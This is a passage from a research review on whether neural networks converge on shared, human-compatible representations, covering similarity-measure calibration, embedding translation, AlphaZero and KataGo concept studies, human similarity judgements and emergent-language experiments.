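Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the original 1,024 images. CKA's correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. When they replaced the image models with video models, they again found a trend for neighbours but not for CKA, and only with the larger video models. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

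In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that the two measures in this comparison differ in two ways. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They added a global measure that ignores exact distances. It counts the links shared by two models' minimum spanning trees, where each tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. In the same 204 pairs, this overlap also generally rose with model size after calibration. They then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the two models. At a setting where a 10% difference in length cuts a link's weight to about 0.39, only 35% of the tree score and 39% of the neighbour score remained. In stricter settings, the trend with size faded.

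The tree result is not fully independent of nearest-neighbour agreement, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links the two models shared. The remaining links matched more often than expected by chance in nearly every pair of models, but it is unresolved whether this agreement grows with model size.

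Shi and colleagues also questioned whether CKA's trend really disappears. The threshold for a best-of-all-layers score depends on the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the best-matching pair. If that chance level grows faster than the real score, calibration can reverse the trend. The table shows the correlation between language-model size and the best CKA score in four families of models, averaged over vision models.

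| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues instead compared layers chosen in advance from the middle or end of the network, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family, so it is premature to say that global convergence has failed. However, the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends are each based on only three model sizes. Shi and colleagues had also predicted that calibrating every pair of layers separately would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but it fell to −0.88.

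The neighbour score's rise with model size survives shuffling, but it can depend on capping extreme activations before comparing models, as Huh and colleagues did. When Shi and colleagues compared middle layers in the BLOOMZ family without the cap, the neighbour score's correlation with size went from 0.84 to −0.92, and CKA's from 0.70 to −1.00. The cause may be the few enormous activations that Delisle and Tan found in language models, since these can dominate every distance. There is therefore much stronger evidence that models agree well above chance than that their agreement grows with scale.

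### What happens with more images

Enlarging the collection changes what the neighbour score measures. The nearest neighbour of a sports car may be a lorry among 1,024 Wikipedia images, because nothing closer is available, but it will be a very similar car among millions. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two sensible choices that don't match: a vision model finds a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

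Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 images as queries and searched for their neighbours in collections of up to 15 million. With k = 10, the similarity score between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure could still detect similarity. When they instead set k to 1% of the collection's size, the score across modalities stayed about the same.

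The trend with model ability followed the same pattern. With a million images, better language models were no longer more closely aligned with vision models at k = 10, but they were when k was 1% of the images. The original setting of 10 neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so Huh and colleagues measured alignment at the level of broad categories, and the neighbourhoods that Gröger and colleagues called local were just as broad.

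Shi and colleagues repeated the test on photographs from COCO, a standard set of captioned images, and estimated how fast the score at k = 10 falls as images are added. Each time the number of images quadrupled, the typical score between a vision model and a language model fell by slightly more than half. The score between two vision models fell by about a quarter, and the score between two copies of a language model trained from different random seeds hardly changed. If the models shared only a fixed set of broad categories, the score would have fallen by about three quarters. This suggests that vision and language models share somewhat more than broad categories, but agree much less than two models of the same kind. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to the finer scale of the comparison.

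This result counts more against the Platonic hypothesis than against the natural abstraction hypothesis. Full convergence would require representations to agree at every scale, but natural abstractions are supposed to be compact summaries, which might omit details such as a car's exact pose. However, agreement on broad categories is much easier to achieve, and it is only weak evidence that the models share a concept as specific as a particular breed of dog.

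Koepke and colleagues compared vision and language models on ImageNet, a set of photographs labelled by category, with captions of up to 500 words. They expressed the similarity between vision and language models as a percentage of the similarity between two vision models. It was 83 to 92% when measured with CKA, but only 51 to 58% with a rank correlation over all pairwise distances, which depends on their whole ordering. Longer captions raised the scores up to about 100 to 250 words and made little difference after that, so missing detail in the captions does not seem to explain the whole gap.

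They describe the remaining difference as one of fine structure, but the evidence for this is mixed. The rank correlation was 0.75 when they kept only the three main directions of variation in each model, and it fell to 0.55 as they restored the rest. However, among images of the same category, agreement across modalities reached 77 to 85% of the level for vision models, a higher percentage than for the images as a whole.

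Koepke and colleagues also used 55 language models to check whether more capable models were still more similar to vision models, as in 2024. The trend partly held for tests of text prediction and common sense. For tests of reasoning and knowledge, newer models were no more similar to vision models than older ones, and the old trend line predicted their scores less accurately than their average did. They kept the vision side fixed, so the test doesn't show what would happen if both kinds of model improved together.

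A further experiment replaced the one-to-one pairing with several captions for each image or several images for each caption. The standard score fell even when any caption of the right image counted as a match. The models had not changed, so the fall reflects the measure rather than a loss of shared structure.

### Translation without paired examples

The theorem about natural latents shows when a translation between two minds exists, but not how to find it. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) learned translations between text-embedding models without paired data, that is, without two models' embeddings of the same text.

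The vec2vec method trains on a million embeddings from each of two models, with each model embedding different passages of Wikipedia-based text. Small networks, trained with four objectives, convert each model's embeddings into a shared representation and then into either model's format.

- A translated embedding must look like a genuine one to a second network that tries to tell them apart. The same test applies to the common code.
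- Converting an embedding into the common code and back must return the original.
- Translating it into the other model's format and back must also return the original.
- Two texts must be about as similar after translation as before.

Jha and colleagues tested each translation method by using it to translate an embedding from one model, then ranking 8,192 embeddings from a second model by how close they were to the translation. Random ranking would place the right text at about 4,096 on average. For models built on different underlying networks, vec2vec ranked the right text first 82 to 100% of the time, and the text's average rank was between 1.0 and 2.9. The test shows little for three models built on the same underlying network, BERT, because their embeddings already matched almost perfectly without translation.

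The cosine between translated and true embeddings is a less useful score here. It was 0.75 for one pair of models, but a standard matching method reached 0.70 on the same pair without getting a single text right.

This is stronger evidence of shared structure than a neighbour score, because the method had to match texts using the relations among them within each space. It could not have done so if many different rotations of a space had looked equally plausible. The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that networks share only local neighbourhoods, at least for text models. But the translation is fragile. Removing any one of several parts of the training reduced performance to roughly chance, and Jha and colleagues had to train several times from different starting points and keep the best run.

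Vec2vec also worked less well on unfamiliar material. On medical records, translation between different underlying networks ranked the right record first 1 to 60% of the time. Results for CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, ranged from near zero to 72%. The CLIP test used only text, so it doesn't show that vec2vec can match photographs with sentences. Jha and colleagues limit their version of the hypothesis to networks with the same training objective and modality.

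### Models of molecules, materials and proteins

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models on molecules, materials and proteins. Human categories influence these data less than they influence photographs and captions, which reflect what people choose to record. Some models take the three-dimensional positions of atoms as input, others take molecules written as strings of letters, and others take protein sequences or structures. The set also included general language models.

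The study took embeddings from each model's last hidden layer for structures in five datasets, with 50,000 structures from each of the four datasets of molecules and materials. Its main similarity measure is a version of CKA that focuses on nearest neighbours. Using one fixed layer avoids inflated scores from searching many layers, and large samples reduce the inflation from embedding width. The study did not correct the scores by shuffling, but included a random baseline among the models.

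Models with the same type of input were the most alike. Models that read strings were also clearly similar to models that read atomic positions, even though the strings don't give the shape of a molecule. In this dataset of small molecules near their resting shapes, the pattern of bonds contains most of the relevant information, so the two kinds of input are close to the one-to-one case. Protein-sequence and protein-structure models matched nearly twice as strongly as the best pairs of string and atomic-position models for small molecules.

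Edamadaka and colleagues then compared models that predict the energy of a material. The smaller a model's error, the more its representation resembled that of the best model. They found a similar trend for small molecules using a global measure of similarity, although one family, MACE-OFF, predicted energies well without resembling the other good models. Part of the trend is unsurprising, because the last layer feeds directly into the prediction, so accurate models must all encode the energy there. The trend is still useful evidence, since accurate predictions do not determine how the rest of the layer arranges the structures.

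Models of different designs trained on the same materials were more alike than models of the same design trained on different materials. This fits the view that shared training data explains much of the convergence. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also favours this explanation for most of the language models it tested.

When materials models were given large molecules unlike anything in their training, they predicted energies badly, yet their representations became more similar to each other by global measures. Nearly all the models had collapsed to representations that contained little information about the molecules and missed the same important features. Two networks can therefore have a high similarity score because neither can tell the inputs apart in the ways that matter. Experimenters need to check performance as well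 as similarity before treating agreement as evidence of knowledge.

### From similar geometry to shared concepts

Networks that keep the same information can arrange it differently depending on how they were trained. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct data using only weighted sums, on separate samples from the same source. Without a penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs at any finite sample size met their standards for agreement on neighbours or on CKA. With the penalty, pairs agreed reliably once each autoencoder had about 4,000 examples. At those sample sizes, the autoencoders reliably kept the same subspace of the data with or without the penalty, so the penalty affected only how they arranged it. A researcher who relied on CKA would have wrongly concluded that the unpenalised networks had learned different information.

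The choice of measure also affects what counts as shared. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) contrasts methods that compare whole representations, ignoring changes such as rotation and scaling, with dictionary methods such as sparse autoencoders, which assume that only a few separate concepts are active at a time. Whole-representation methods can find agreement where dictionary methods find none, as with the gear's sum and difference.

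Similarity also does not settle what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis cannot support conclusions about reality without some independent way to determine a representation's content. If most photographs of cows include grass, for example, two networks could group those photographs together because both had learned about cows, both had learned about grass, or one had learned about cows and the other about grass. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings from different modalities have similar structure but rejects the claim that they converge to an underlying reality. Huh and colleagues treat that reality as a probability distribution over events, but the paper points out that this distribution is not itself a representation, so it is unclear how representations could converge to it.

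A test of shared concepts would have to check whether something specific survives translation between networks. Jha and colleagues came close to this when they translated embeddings of tweets and medical records and then looked for the nearest topic or disease name in the second model's space. For models built on different underlying networks, translation preserved the broad subject of tweets about as well as using a single model's own embeddings throughout, with the nearest topic right for 24 to 37% of tweets. Translation usually lost a patient's particular disease, as the ten nearest disease names included a correct one for only 9 to 36% of medical records, compared with 76 to 100% without translation.

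## Machine concepts compared with human concepts

Human-compatibility raises three separate questions: whether people and machines have the same categories, whether they see the same structure within each category, and whether they treat unusual cases alike. Two minds might sort animals into dogs and non-dogs in the same way, yet disagree about whether a husky is more like a poodle or a wolf. They might agree about huskies too, but disagree about a shaved dog with painted stripes. There is good evidence that people and machines share many categories. The evidence on finer structure is mixed, and machines matched people poorly in the best-studied unusual case.

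The cleanest evidence comes from systems that trained without human examples, since these can't have copied their concepts from people.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human concepts in its network in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). They treated a concept as any function that turns a chess position into a number, such as whether a player still has both bishops or how freely the pieces can move. Many of their concepts came from the formulas in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and they wrote 116 more themselves.

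For each concept, the researchers trained linear probes on each of the network's 20 blocks, at many points during the network's training. Each probe could use only a small share of the activations. They also trained probes on the raw board input and on an untrained network, to check that the probes' accuracy came partly from what the network had learned.

Many concepts followed the same pattern. The probes did badly at every depth until about 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, accuracy rose quickly with depth through the first half of the network, then levelled off. According to the longer 2021 version of McGrath and colleagues' paper, a probe halfway through the trained network explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score of a position. A second training run gave very similar results.

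McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's own evaluation of a position using only the difference between the two sides in the number of each kind of piece. By about 128,000 training steps, the weight assigned to each kind of piece had settled near the value chess players commonly use, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns. King safety and mobility became important later than piece values. These results are stronger evidence than the probes provide, because they concern the network's output as well as what can be read from its activations.

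*Natural Abstractions* cites AlphaZero's chess concepts as evidence that machines discover human abstractions. This seems fair because the training did not reward resemblance to people, but some of the concepts, such as check, follow almost directly from the rules, which every player has to learn. The AlphaZero study did not intervene on the network's activations, so it could not show that the network uses the concepts. Its probes failed on some concepts, especially ones about pawns, perhaps partly because each probe could use only a limited number of activations. All the test positions came from human games, which rarely contain positions where a human concept and a machine concept would differ.

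The human concepts do not cover much of what AlphaZero contains. When the researchers broke the activations into recurring patterns without using human labels, they could not explain most of those in the later layers. Separate training runs also led to different styles of play. In one well-known opening, two of four runs produced a strong preference for one reply, and the other two produced a strong preference for another. Many experts consider the two replies equally good, so this is weak evidence against convergence. The split suggests that the concepts are more stable than the choices a player makes with them.

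Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They probed it for six strategic ideas, such as control of the centre. The probes were 70 to 85% accurate in the early layers but only 50 to 65% accurate by the fifteenth of 18 layers. They concluded that the network's representations become alien in deeper layers. A more modest explanation is that the early layers still contain a description of the board, from which a probe can derive some of these ideas, while the later layers keep mainly the information needed to choose a move.

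Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places. Accuracy fell for every concept and every type of probe, by between 1 and 12 percentage points. They took this as a sign that the network had memorised familiar patterns. However, they used only 40 Chess960 positions for each concept, so any single figure could be several percentage points off. The probes were also trained only on standard chess, so their accuracy could have fallen even if the network's concepts carried over to Chess960.

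### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If AlphaZero has concepts that people lack, the hypothesis predicts that people can learn them from a few examples. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this prediction with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

They extracted the concepts in several steps.

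1. AlphaZero searches many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it considered worse, and looked for a direction in the network's activations that scored the preferred one higher at every step. They favoured directions that used few activations.

2. They collected other positions where the same direction separated the better plan from the worse one. These served as examples of the concept.

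3. They tested whether the concept was teachable, using an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the examples. They trained it on some examples and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

4. They kept a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than activations from human games could. This removed another 27.1% of those that remained.

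Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

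Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give that average a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because such a mix of gains and losses implies at least 0.3. The overall improvement is still unlikely to be pure chance.

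It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small weakness near the enemy king, so that it can give up its queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural developing move. After seeing several solutions like this, a strong player might simply start looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level are less prone to it. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they also trained a control on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned much less. The grandmaster study had no similar control, though one would have helped.

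The researchers also found it hard to say what the puzzles for a given concept had in common. The result is therefore decent evidence that people can learn some of what AlphaZero has learned, but weaker evidence that they acquired the same concept. It also provides little evidence about how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded nearly all the candidate concepts.

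### Go positions that amateurs read correctly

The strongest evidence against a match between machine and human concepts comes from Go, where players try to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Players learn early to judge whether a group of stones is safe. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing itself and is far better than any human in ordinary games. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that beat KataGo more than 97% of the time at superhuman settings. Even amateurs could beat this opponent. It won by steering KataGo into positions that KataGo badly misjudged.

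Many of these positions contain a large group of stones connected in a ring. KataGo often treats such a group as safe when a fairly weak human player could see that it is not. According to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the finding, the program typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until a move or two before it loses the stones.

David Wu, who created KataGo, offered a likely explanation in the comments. A group's safety depends partly on its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo's network passes information only between neighbouring points at each layer, so it may count liberties by passing running totals along a chain of stones. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can circulate and include the same liberties repeatedly. Wu estimated that large rings matter in fewer than one game in a thousand,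 so training put very little pressure on the network to learn a better method.

If Wu is right, KataGo has a rule of thumb that nearly always agrees with the human concept of a safe group, but it does not have the concept itself. The post calls this a point against the natural abstraction hypothesis, because Go has few concepts and this is one of the most basic. It adds that the result would matter much less if a little extra training fixed the problem.

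In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on these positions would correct KataGo's weakness. KataGo's developers had already added examples to its training, and the new version never lost to the original opponent. But after further training, the opponent won up to 92% of games against it by slightly varying its old strategy. Tseng and colleagues then trained a version of KataGo for nine rounds against successive opponents. A new opponent, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as that version, still beat it in 81% of games. The variations hardly affect how difficult the positions are for people, but what the network learned about one did not carry over reliably to the next.

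This weakens the argument that KataGo had too little exposure, although a different kind of training might still work. Tseng and colleagues also built a professional-level program on a transformer, which can connect distant points directly, and it had the same weakness, so the way KataGo's network passes information can't be the whole explanation. They suspect that training a program only on games against itself is part of the cause.

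Wu checked three other Go programs by hand, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and found that they all make very large errors in the same kind of position. The programs agree with each other but disagree with people, so convergence among machines is a poor guide to compatibility with human concepts in this case. Their agreement is not very surprising, since they all used similar networks and training.

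The disagreement would barely show up in the mathematics of natural latents. Suppose two players judge whether groups are safe and differ on one group in a thousand. Knowing the first player's judgement leaves at most about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the second's. By that measure their concepts are nearly identical, yet an opponent who can seek out the exceptions will win most of the games. Average error in bits is therefore a poor test of whether two minds will agree in unusual cases, particularly if someone is looking for those cases.

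### Choosing the odd one out

Board games are human inventions with only a few concepts. For everyday objects, researchers often show three pictures and ask which is the odd one out. The largest collection of answers comes from the THINGS project. It contains 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects by 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025).

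To test a network, an experimenter takes its internal code for each of three pictures and calculates how similar each pair is. The picture left out of the most similar pair is the network's answer. Guessing gives 33%. A perfect score is impossible because people often disagree with each other. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) puts the highest achievable accuracy, called the noise ceiling, at about 67%. A network that scored 50% would therefore be about halfway between guessing and this ceiling.

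*Human alignment of neural network representations* found that a vision network's size and design had essentially no effect on its agreement with people, while its training data and objective mattered much more. Networks represented food and animals in a fairly human way but did worse on royal and sports-related objects. The researchers also used human answers from one dataset to learn a linear transformation of the networks' internal representations, which substantially improved agreement on two other datasets where people had arranged pictures by similarity. This suggests that the networks already contained much of the relevant information but weighted it differently than people do.

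The task mostly tests distinctions between broad categories. If the 1,854 objects were divided into 20 equal categories, only about 1 in 400 random sets of three would come from a single category. A network could therefore do well by separating animals from vehicles and tools, even if the similarities it assigned between animals were quite different from people's.

A single score also doesn't explain why people and networks agree, so *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) proposes comparing the dimensions behind their judgements. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to language models, some of which also accept images. They collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements from the models and described each object by its position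 on 66 dimensions that accounted for the choices. The news agency Xinhua (2025) reported that these dimensions correlated strongly with activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories. Models that accept images made choices closer to people's than text-only models did.

Text-only models differ from people on features tied to the senses and movement. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used concept representations from Llama 3 70B to predict the THINGS judgements. The predictions stayed below the noise ceiling, which this study put at 67.67%, and the representations differed from human ones on visual dimensions. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared about 4,442 word concepts in people and language models. The models matched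 people on features that don't depend on the senses or movement, but not on those that do.

These gaps do not count heavily against the hypothesis, because a model that has never seen or touched anything lacks the relevant exposure. Models that accept images agree more closely with humans, which fits this explanation. The matches are not strong evidence for the hypothesis either, since all these models learned from material that people had made.

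Two minds can also differ when they have the same categories. Calling robins and penguins "birds" saves effort but discards what distinguishes them, so every mind has to balance simplicity against detail. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) studies this trade-off, and Lomasov and colleagues cite it for the finding that people and language models compress information differently. This is some evidence that human and machine concepts differ in their finer details. The difference matters less for the hypothesis if people and models are simplifying the same underlying concepts, and more if the detail they discard changes which things they treat as similar.

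Ordinary photographs also reveal little about unusual cases, because most of the cues in them agree. A normal picture of a cat has both a cat's shape and a cat's fur. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* found that image classifiers relied more on texture, whereas people rely more on shape. Classifiers and people will usually give the same label, but they can disagree about a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. One possible reason for this difference is that people learn to see from moving scenes, while these classifiers learned from still images. Training classifiers on video would be a good test of that explanation.

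### Comparisons with brain recordings

Brain recordings provide a comparison that does not depend on what people say or choose. Some of the oldest evidence comes from comparing animal species. *Natural Abstractions* quotes an overview by Jan Kirchner, who notes that fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to edges at a particular angle. But these neurons form a pinwheel pattern in the visual cortex of only some species. Different brains can therefore extract the same information and organise it differently, as separately trained networks do.

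*Universal dimensions of visual representation* reports that the dimensions most vision networks share are also the ones that best match the human brain. The researchers examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different designs and training tasks, and measured how consistently each dimension appeared across networks. They then compared the networks with fMRI recordings, which track blood flow in the brain, taken while people looked at natural images.

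This is good evidence for both convergence and human-compatibility, because each network could instead have matched the brain through its own peculiar features. But reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. Ten dimensions are enough to separate many broad kinds of image, but probably far too few to capture everything people know about particular animals or tools. Two networks could therefore match the brain almost equally well and still differ in most of their finer concepts. A better test of these finer concepts would use many images from a single category, such as dogs, and compare each network's match to the brain with how well one person's brain recordings predict another's.

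## Languages invented by communicating agents

Words that machines invent themselves offer another way to compare machines with people. In experiments on *emergent language*, artificial agents start with meaningless symbols and develop a code while learning to solve a task together, and they are rewarded only for coordinating successfully. If they have fewer symbols than things to talk about, the code has to group some things under the same symbol. If the world has natural divisions, such as the one between dogs and everything else, the code should follow them, and so should the codes of other populations of agents that have had no contact with the first.

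Any two words could swap meanings without affecting the agents' success, so only the way the agents group things under words is evidence about their abstractions. This evidence is indirect, because an agent may track distinctions that it has no word for. The advantage of studying these languages is that most of the agents have no human words to copy.

### The signalling game

Most of these experiments use a version of the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969.

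1. The program picks a target, such as a colour or a photograph, and usually one or more distractors.

2. The speaker sees the target, and in some versions the distractors too. It sends a message through a narrow channel, typically one symbol or a short string of symbols from a fixed vocabulary.

3. The listener receives the message, sees the candidates in random order, and picks one.

4. If the listener picks the target, both agents receive a reward.

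5. A learning algorithm adjusts both networks so that rewarded choices become more likely, and the game repeats, often millions of times.

The first messages are random. By chance, the speaker sends one symbol for red things slightly more often than it sends the others. The listener then does slightly better by treating that symbol as a sign of red, and the reward strengthens the association in both agents.

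*Topographic similarity* is the usual measure of structure in the resulting code. It is the correlation, over all pairs of items, between how different the items are and how different their messages are. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025), for example, measures the difference between two images by the distance between their embeddings, and the difference between two messages by edit distance, the number of symbols one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other. Here are two possible codes for four objects.

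| Object | Orderly code | Scrambled code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | AX | AX |
| Red square | AY | BY |
| Blue circle | BX | BX |
| Blue square | BY | AY |

If the difference between two objects is the number of attributes in which they differ, the orderly code scores 1. The scrambled code, in which the messages for the two red objects share no symbol, scores −0.5. Agents using either code would win every game, because each object has its own message.

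A high score shows only that messages reflect the experimenter's measure of distance. A low score is not good evidence against natural categories either. For example, English has separate words for dogs and wolves, but the spelling of the words doesn't reflect how alike the animals are. When each message is a single word, looking at which things share a word is more useful.

### Codes that work without human categories

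In 2017, several research groups were reporting that agents had developed languages people could interpret. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) showed how much this depends on the rules of the game. The agents' world had 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four styles and four shapes. An answerer saw the object, while a questioner knew which two attributes it had to report. They exchanged two rounds of one-symbol questions and answers. The agents trained on about 80% of the objects and learned to answer perfectly for those in every version of the game. The table gives their success on the rest.

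| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Both attributes right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pairs of symbols, like serial numbers. The second version had exactly one question symbol for each attribute and one answer symbol for each value, but the agents didn't use them that way. The questioner conveyed the whole task in its first question, and the two answers together picked out one of 16 combinations, so neither answer had a fixed meaning. The agents developed a code with separate symbols for shape, colour and style only in the third version. Their 74.4% accuracy on new objects in that version rests on few cases, since about 13 objects and six possible tasks give only 78 answers,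 of which 58 were right.

The result is evidence against the idea that rewarding coordination is enough to produce human-like language, but it is weaker evidence against natural abstractions. Every combination of attributes occurs exactly once in this world, so an object's colour gives no information about its shape, and there is no redundant information for a natural latent to capture. Colour, style and shape are separate only because the inputs and tasks specify them separately. The agents also received no reward during training for handling new objects, the case in which the orderly code is better.

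Photographs have the correlations that this world lacks. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated an earlier experiment in which the speaker and listener saw the same two photographs of different kinds of thing, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The speaker had 100 symbols for telling the listener which photograph was the target. The agents learned to communicate in 96 of 100 training runs. Bouchacourt and Baroni then measured how similar pairs of images were in each agent's internal code. The speaker's similarities correlated with the listener's at 0.98, but each agent's correlated with those of the input at only 0.33.

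The agents' input came from a vision network trained to recognise object categories, so photographs of the same kind of thing already had similar representations. The agents lost much of this structure. The similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the speaker's code, while the similarity between photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

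When Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the photographs with random noise, the agents still succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The speaker's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of noise pairs when the target and distractor swapped roles. The speaker therefore seems to have used symbols more to compare the two images, as in "the darker one", than to name what they showed, as in "beaver".

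In a harder version, the ​listener and speaker saw different photographs of the same kinds of thing, such as two different beavers and two different bayonets. Only 19 of 100 runs succeeded, and the best agents were right 83% of the time on photographs and 87% on noise. Bouchacourt and Baroni concluded that the agents had not extracted any information about concepts. That goes a little too far, because to succeed with different photographs, the agents must use some feature that photographs of the same kind of thing tend to share. Their success on noise shows that the code could work without categories, but agents that compared pictures by such a feature would also succeed on noise. The game created little need for categories, since almost any difference is enough to tell two pictures apart.

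The experiment also shows why agreement between a speaker and its listener is poor evidence for convergence. The two trained together and earned a reward only when they agreed, whereas the hypothesis predicts agreement between groups that trained apart.

### The trade-off behind colour names

Colour naming has produced the best positive results, partly because so much human data is available for comparison. The World Color Survey recorded how speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips. Languages differ in how many colour words they have and where the boundaries between colours fall, but their naming systems are far more alike than they would be by chance.

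Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, explain the pattern as a compromise between simple and precise vocabularies. In the notation of later papers, an efficient naming system minimises

I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

- M is the meaning the speaker wants to convey. Perception is inexact, so a meaning is a bell-shaped spread of probability over similar colours, centred on one chip.
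- W is the word.
- U is the colour itself, drawn from that spread.
- I(M;W) is the *complexity* of the system, the number of bits about the intended meaning that the word carries.
- I(W;U) is its *accuracy*, the number of bits the word gives the listener about the colour.
- β is the weight on accuracy. At β = 1 or below, a single word for everything is optimal. As β grows without limit, every colour gets its own word.

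Suppose there are only four colours, two similar reds and two similar blues, all equally common. A speaker who means one shade puts 75% probability on it and 25% on the shade similar to it.

| Naming system | Complexity, in bits | Accuracy, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
| One word for the reds, one for the blues | 1 | 1 |
| Two words, each covering one red and one blue | 1 | 0.19 |
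| A word for each colour | 2 | 1.19 |

The second and third systems are equally complex, but the second is far more accurate because its words group similar colours together. Giving each of the two reds and two blues its own word would double the complexity and add only 0.19 bits of accuracy. The system with just "red" and "blue" is therefore the best of the four for any β between 1 and about 5.3.

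For the real chips, the best possible accuracy at each level of complexity forms a curve. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that human languages lie close to this curve, with accuracy about 0.18 bits below it on average. The optimal systems also resembled the human ones, although the researchers adjusted only β for each language.

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, tested whether artificial agents would develop color-naming systems similar to those of human languages. The speaker saw one color chip and sent one of 1,024 words, so it could have given every chip its own name. The listener had to choose between that chip and one distractor. The researchers varied how different the distractor had to be from the chip, to represent societies that need finer or coarser distinctions.

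The codes from all 60 successful runs lay close to the curve. Their complexity ranged from 0.84 to 2.8 bits, almost the same as the human range of 0.84 to 2.65. A different word for every chip would take about 8.4 bits. The agents' codes stayed simple even though more complex codes could do better at the game. Their best codes used 2.2 to 2.7 bits and succeeded 95 to 99% of the time, while codes that Chaabouni and colleagues built with a clustering algorithm needed 3.1 to 5.4 bits to succeed every time.

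The agents' colour codes seem to be efficient mainly because the channel is narrow, limited to discrete words. A common method lets the speaker send a blend of several words during training. The more blending Chaabouni and colleagues allowed, the more complex the codes became, and with the most blending they were also clearly less efficient. Giving the speaker a larger network made the codes simpler, but only when the channel was discrete. Chaabouni and colleagues concluded that efficient colour naming probably comes from communicating in discrete symbols rather than anything specific to human biology. Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020), in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, had also obtained near-optimal codes, in a game where the channel was noisy and the listener had to reconstruct the colour from the word alone.

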